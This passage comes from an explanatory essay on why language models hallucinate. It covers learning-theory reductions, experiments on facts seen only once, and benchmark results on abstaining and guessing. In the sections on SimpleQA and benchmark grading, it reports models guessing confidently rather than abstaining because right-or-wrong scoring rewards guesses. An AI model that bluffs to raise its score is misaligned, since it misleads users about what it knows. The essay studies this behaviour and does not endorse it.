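- Draw random strings that this rule allows. At first the rule is far too permissive, so nearly all of them are invalid, and the algorithm can label them as errors without asking anyone.
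- Find a new rule that accepts the valid examples and rejects these errors.
- Keep only the strings that every rule so far allows, and repeat.

Each round at least halves the set while keeping nearly all the valid strings. A classifier trained inside the final set is accurate enough to use for generation.

This requires sampling from the strings that several rules allow at once and estimating how many there are. Kalavasis and his co-authors prove that without this ability, efficient classification doesn't guarantee efficient generation. They construct a class of rules for which a program can efficiently find a rule to fit any labelled examples, learn to classify from averages over the data, and sample from the strings that any single known rule allows. But if a suitable digital signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn to generate from the class. They found the construction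 using GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model.

The same paper also gives an example in which judging is harder to learn than generating. In online learning, a classifier labels texts in an order that an opponent chooses and sees the right label after each one. Assuming basic cryptography is secure, there is a class for which learning to classify this way is infeasible but learning to generate is efficient. A classifier for the same class can still learn efficiently from random examples, so whether judging is harder depends on the conditions under which the classifier learns.

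An earlier theorem, from Xiao's *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, comes closer to a general answer. It covers very broad classes, such as everything that circuits up to a certain size can compute. If no efficient algorithm can learn to classify examples from an efficient process in such a class, then none can learn to generate in it. The proof treats each labelled example as a text and learns to generate more of them. The resulting generator produces an example together with its label, so it may not be able to label an example it is given. But an algorithm that can learn every generator in the class can also run circuits backwards, which makes it possible to recover the label.

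The theorem applies only to the broad class as a whole. Xiao also gives narrower classes in which learning to classify is hard and learning to generate is easy. In one of them, which again uses squares modulo N, a program can easily choose a label and then construct a number to match it, but someone given only the number can't find the label. So in terms of computing time, generating is harder than judging for the hardest problems taken together, but not for every problem.

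### Asking a model for a verdict

People who compare generating with judging in chatbots usually ask the model for a verdict. *The Generative AI Paradox* by West, Lu and colleagues (2023) did this with the language and image models of the time. The researchers asked each model to produce something, then tested whether it could pick the right option from several or answer questions about what it had produced. The models often matched or outperformed people at generating but did worse than people on the tests of understanding. These results seem to contradict the idea that generating is harder.

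Later work has focused on whether a model can improve its answers by checking them. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 conference paper by Song and colleagues, defines a generation–verification gap as the improvement a model gets from scoring its own answers and favouring those it scores highly. They found that one version of this gap grows steadily with the amount of computing used in pretraining. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, by Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025), instead addresses a shortfall, in which models often produce a right answer among many attempts but the available judges fail to pick it out. The paper proposes combining several imperfect judges.

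These findings are compatible. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly on a single attempt, gets at least one of ten attempts right for 95% of questions, and reaches 75% when we choose the attempt it scores highest. Its judgement adds 15 percentage points, but a perfect judge would add another 20. For a birthday that never appeared in training, neither making ten attempts nor choosing among them could help much. If the attempts are random dates and the judge knows nothing about the person, choosing among them is no better than taking the first.

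None of this directly tests the theorem, because a verdict and the threshold classifier use different probabilities. The classifier uses the probability the model assigns to "3 May" as a response to "When was Ann born?". A verdict depends on the probability it assigns to "yes" as a response to "Was Ann born on 3 May?". These are responses to different prompts, and the theorem doesn't connect them. If the original birthday model always answered "yes" to the second kind of question, its verdicts would be wrong on half of a balanced test, while its threshold classifier would still be wrong on only 10%.

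A model's verdict on whether a text is valid is itself a generated response to a question with two possible answers. If exactly one answer is valid, the multiple-choice bound applies to the verdict too, but it uses a separate is-it-valid problem, where the texts to classify are verdicts. A model can also reason before giving a verdict, for example by spelling out a word to check a letter count, whereas the threshold classifier uses only the probability the model gave to the original response.

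The choice of test examples matters just as much. Experiments on self-checking usually have a model judge its own answers, whereas the is-it-valid problem uses training texts and random errors. The difference is large for the original birthday model, which answers a fifth of the questions wrongly. The classifier, which uses the model's own probabilities, accepts the 80 birthdays that the model has learned and rejects all of its guesses. It therefore catches every error, and is wrong about the model's answers only when a guess happens to be right, which is about 0.05% of the time.

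The bluffing model, which puts all its probability on one wrong date for each of the 20 people, has almost the same misclassification rate on the is-it-valid problem, but its classifier accepts all of its wrong answers. Whether a model's probabilities can expose its errors thus depends on whether it spreads them over many answers or concentrates them on one. Research summarised in the OpenAI preprint suggests that real models often show signs of their errors. Their replies to direct questions and their internal activity both help predict whether a statement is accurate, and inconsistent answers to related questions can reveal a hallucination. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday.

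### How new is the reduction?

The OpenAI preprint describes its reduction from supervised to unsupervised learning as novel to the best of its authors' knowledge. Supervised learning here means classifying from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning means fitting a distribution to unlabelled text. The general approach of using the hardness of a classification problem to show that learning a distribution is hard is much older.

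In 1994, Kearns and colleagues started from a classification problem known as noisy parity. Each example is a string of bits, and its label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. A fixed share of the labels are wrong. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the correct labels. Kearns and colleagues attached each label to the end of its string and treated the result as an unlabelled text. A simple machine with a limited number of states can generate such texts. An algorithm that could learn an accurate evaluator for these texts could also label new strings. It would compare the probability of the string followed by 0 with that of the string followed by 1, and choose the larger. That would solve noisy parity, so learning the evaluator must be hard too.

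This already contains the central step of the hallucination result, which is to use a fitted model's probabilities as a classifier and conclude that the model can't be good if the classifier can't be. Xiao's 2010 theorem goes further in one respect, because it requires only a generator. Xiao summarises it as showing that unsupervised learning is as hard as supervised learning. The preprint's discussion of related work mentions neither paper.

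Kearns and his co-authors conclude that an efficient algorithm can't approximate certain distributions, and Xiao concludes that one can't imitate certain generators. Neither conclusion is about errors in generated text, since a model could fail in either way and still produce only valid text, as the abstaining model does. Kalai and colleagues use validity itself as the label, so no one has to label the texts, and they give an explicit lower bound on any particular model's error rate. Their inequality also needs no cryptographic assumption, although some of its applications do.

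The related 2018 algorithm by Hanneke, Kalai and two co-authors can query a judge about whether particular texts are valid, and it uses the answers to help with generation. The reduction instead attributes generation errors to the difficulty of classifying texts as valid or invalid.

The claim of novelty is therefore too broad if it refers to any reduction from supervised to unsupervised learning. It is more convincing for the inequality that relates how often a model generates errors to how well its probabilities separate valid texts from random errors.

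## How well does the result describe real models?

Because the inequality is a theorem, no correctly measured model can violate it. An experiment could still measure its terms for a real base model and show how much of the model's error rate the bound accounts for. No published study appears to have measured all three of the misclassification rate, the calibration gap δ and the generative error rate for the same model. The closest experiments test the arbitrary-facts bound, which uses the singleton rate instead of the misclassification rate.

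### What a direct test would need

Researchers could make the test manageable by inventing 10,000 people, giving each a random birthday, and training a small network from scratch on questions and answers in which some of the people appear often, some once and some never. With a fixed date format, each question has 364 possible wrong answers, so the cut-off is 1/364.

The researchers would then compute the model's probability for every date and for "I don't know", about 3.7 million probabilities. The average probability on wrong dates is the generative error rate. Comparing each probability with the cut-off gives the misclassification rate. To calculate δ, they would also need the total probability that the training distribution assigns to the answers above the cut-off, which they know because they designed the distribution.

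The difference between the bound and the actual error rate would be the most informative result. A small difference means the model spreads its errors thinly over many dates, as the original birthday model does. If the difference is large, the model probably concentrates its errors on a few dates, and the theorem explains little of its behaviour.

These measurements are much harder on a full-size base model. Researchers would have to count the plausible errors and combine different wordings of the same fact, and they would need the developer to release both the training text and the weights.

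### Experiments on facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested Kalai and Vempala's original bound for models without prompts. Under that bound, the error rate is at least the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration, apart from small corrections. They preferred it to the newer reduction because they could control both quantities through the training data, and considered misclassification rates "less amenable to data-centric intervention".

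Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was a row from the film database IMDb, listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled the singleton rate by changing how often facts were repeated. Each model trained on 10,000 rows and then generated 10,000 more. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated rows that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

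At a singleton rate of 100%, a perfectly calibrated model would have to be wrong nearly all the time. If the theorem's assumptions hold for these data, miscalibration must account for most of the 50-percentage-point gap between that error rate and the observed one, and miscalibration did increase with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns measured it by sorting statements into narrow bands by model probability and adding up the differences between the model and the true distribution. This total is at least as large as δ if the cut-off falls between two bands. The experiments therefore measure the error rate and nearly provide an upper bound on δ, but they don't measure the misclassification rate.

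Miao and Kearns then deliberately made some models less calibrated by counting a few training rows twice. With about 6% of the rows counted twice, the hallucination rate halved in some cases, although the singleton rate of the original data stayed the same.

The experiment was repeated with four small Transformers, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, fine-tuned on 10,000 invented biographies. When the smallest model, T5-Small, was trained on data with a singleton rate of 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced its hallucination rate by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, whose architecture is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8% to 10%.

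With this method, a model that is free to write about anyone can avoid errors by writing about the people it has learned best, but this doesn't help a user who asks about someone else. When Miao and Kearns asked T5-Small for particular facts, its error rate stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition, whereas with ordinary training it would have continued to fall slowly.

The results agree with the direction of the theory but not with any fixed formula. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the type of model and data, so they treated the bound as a guide and did not check it strictly. Kalai and colleagues write that the study, published in *PNAS* in February 2026, "largely corroborates" the relationship. The experiments come from a separate group, but Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem, apparently reviewed the study.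 The reviewers' listed initials and employers match theirs.

Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once. As this share rose, gpt-oss-20b produced more false formulas on unseen materials from the same database, but also more correct ones.

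A model would almost never guess an unseen birthday correctly, but chemistry has patterns that make some unseen formulas more plausible than others. If half the new formulas a model proposes are right, it makes one discovery for every error. If one in ten is right, it makes one discovery for every nine errors. A high singleton rate can therefore lead to discoveries as well as hallucinations.

Calibration mattered here too. When the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on the same examples three or five times, its calibration error rose with the singleton rate, and discoveries no longer increased. The study counts combinations of elements rather than individual facts and does not report the misclassification rate, so it supports the general account more than the inequality itself.

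### Assistants that abstain

The theorem also holds for assistants, but it no longer implies a useful minimum error rate. The signed version of the bound shows why. The classifier accepts a share 1 − FNR of the responses in the training distribution, where FNR is its false-negative rate, so p(A) = 1 − FNR. Substituting this into the bound cancels FNR and leaves

err ≥ p̂(B) + FPR − |V|/|E|

where p̂(B) is the probability that the model gives to responses below the cut-off, and FPR is the share of errors that the classifier accepts. With prompts, the last term becomes max |V_c| / min |E_c|.

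Suppose an assistant gives almost the same response whenever someone repeats a question. Nearly all its probability is on responses above the cut-off, so p̂(B) is close to zero. FPR is also small when a question has many possible wrong answers, because the model can give high probability to only a few of them. The bound is therefore close to zero or negative, whether the assistant's usual response is right, wrong or "I don't know". The published bound subtracts the absolute value of the difference, so it can't be higher than this.

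A comparison in *Nature* shows how much error rates can differ between assistants. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. They ran the test once with the questions alone and once with an instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
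| GPT-5-mini | Plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini was right slightly more often than GPT-5-mini but wrong nearly four times as often. Most of the difference in errors arose because GPT-5-mini abstained more. Adding one instruction raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 20.8% to 76.7% with no change to its weights.

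GPT-5-mini also chose fairly well when to abstain, although only 43% of its answers were right when it could decide for itself. When it was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 points. If the answers it would have given anyway were about as accurate as before, only around 9% of the extra guesses were right.

The newest figures come from a different test, AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many topics. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. These rates measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. A model that knew 80% of the answers and guessed wrongly on 59% of the rest would be wrong on about 12% of all questions.

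The closest equivalent for SimpleQA is wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined, which is 25% for GPT-5-mini and 97% for o4-mini. The questions differ, so the four figures don't form a ranking, but GPT-6.2 Astra evidently still guesses often, even though it came second in factual knowledge among the models tested.

Knowing more facts and abstaining at the right time are separate abilities. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience but ranked 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without access to sources, and that it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score.

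### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation for why hallucination persists after post-training. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess at an unknown birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a developer who selects for accuracy will favour models that guess. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined grade answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a reply with factual errors. This argument about grading and the reduction's inequality do not depend on each other.

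If a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a three-point penalty. To see how scoring affects the case for a safeguard, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores they report with and without a one-point penalty.

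| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. When the prompt stated a penalty and the scoring applied it, the check improved every model's score. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three or nine points, even though the prompt stated the penalty, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

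The experiment shows that a useful safeguard lowers accuracy scores, but not how much this has influenced developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA, so accuracy on one test isn't all that developers consider.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

The claim that hallucination can't be eliminated is older than the reduction. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes earlier work as arguing that hallucinations about the outside world are "a structural inevitability of auto-regressive text generation" (generating text one word at a time). The results it cites include Kalai and Vempala's theorem and two papers, one led by Xu (2024) and one led by Banerjee (2025), that use the theory of computation to show that no program can verify every truth or learn every correct question-and-answer function.

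OpenAI's researchers reject the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The heading in their preprint reads "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", and OpenAI's post for general readers states, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." The researchers' counterexample is the system described earlier, which combines a database with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

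The counterexample refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate. Proofs that no program can answer every question correctly don't apply to a program that may decline to answer. The preprint's heading is too broad even for base models, because a model that always abstains and a perfect copy of the training distribution are both exceptions.

A database with a calculator is too limited to serve as a general assistant, which has to identify which of its answers are wrong. Calibration alone doesn't make this possible. A model that is 75% confident in every answer and right 75% of the time is calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold.

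*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* estimates how many right answers a model would lose by abstaining, using a simulation based on the kind of calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues measured in real models. When the simulated model answers every question, a quarter of its answers are wrong. Reducing the hallucination rate to 5% means discarding 52% of the right answers, which is 39 of the 75 it would give for every 100 questions. A model that could better separate its right answers from its wrong ones would lose fewer.

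Das and Srivastava distinguish two consequences of Kalai and Vempala's theorem: calibrated models hallucinate, and they do so at a rate close to the missing mass. Arguments over whether hallucination is inevitable mostly concern the first. The rate matters more to people who use assistants, as does the number of useful answers they would lose if it were lower. OpenAI's post calls hallucination "a fundamental challenge for all large language models".

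### What search and reasoning change

Search can make the classification problem much easier. Suppose a model looks up Ann's birthday and finds an obituary that gives it. The page becomes part of the prompt, so the simple rule of accepting only the date on the page separates the right answer from the 364 wrong ones. The singleton rate of the training data no longer sets a minimum for the model's error rate, although the page could contain a mistake.

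Web search doesn't help if nobody has published the answer. Kalai and colleagues give unlisted birthdays and impossible questions as examples. Search also doesn't help if the model fails to use it when needed. In November 2025, the researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. The models gave three different wrong answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy", apparently without searching the web.

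Reasoning helps when the answer follows from information the model already has, as in letter counting, but it can't recover a birthday the model has never seen. o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, was still wrong on more than three-quarters of the SimpleQA questions. The GPT-6.2 models had hallucination rates of 59% and 55% at their maximum reasoning effort.

In the chemistry experiments, Uzunoglu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning led to more discoveries, but at every level the number of discoveries still depended on the singleton rate of the training data.

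Reasoning may also help a model decide when to abstain. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. But a model doesn't always have to be more capable to recognise its limits. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to judge whether its Māori is good enough to answer.
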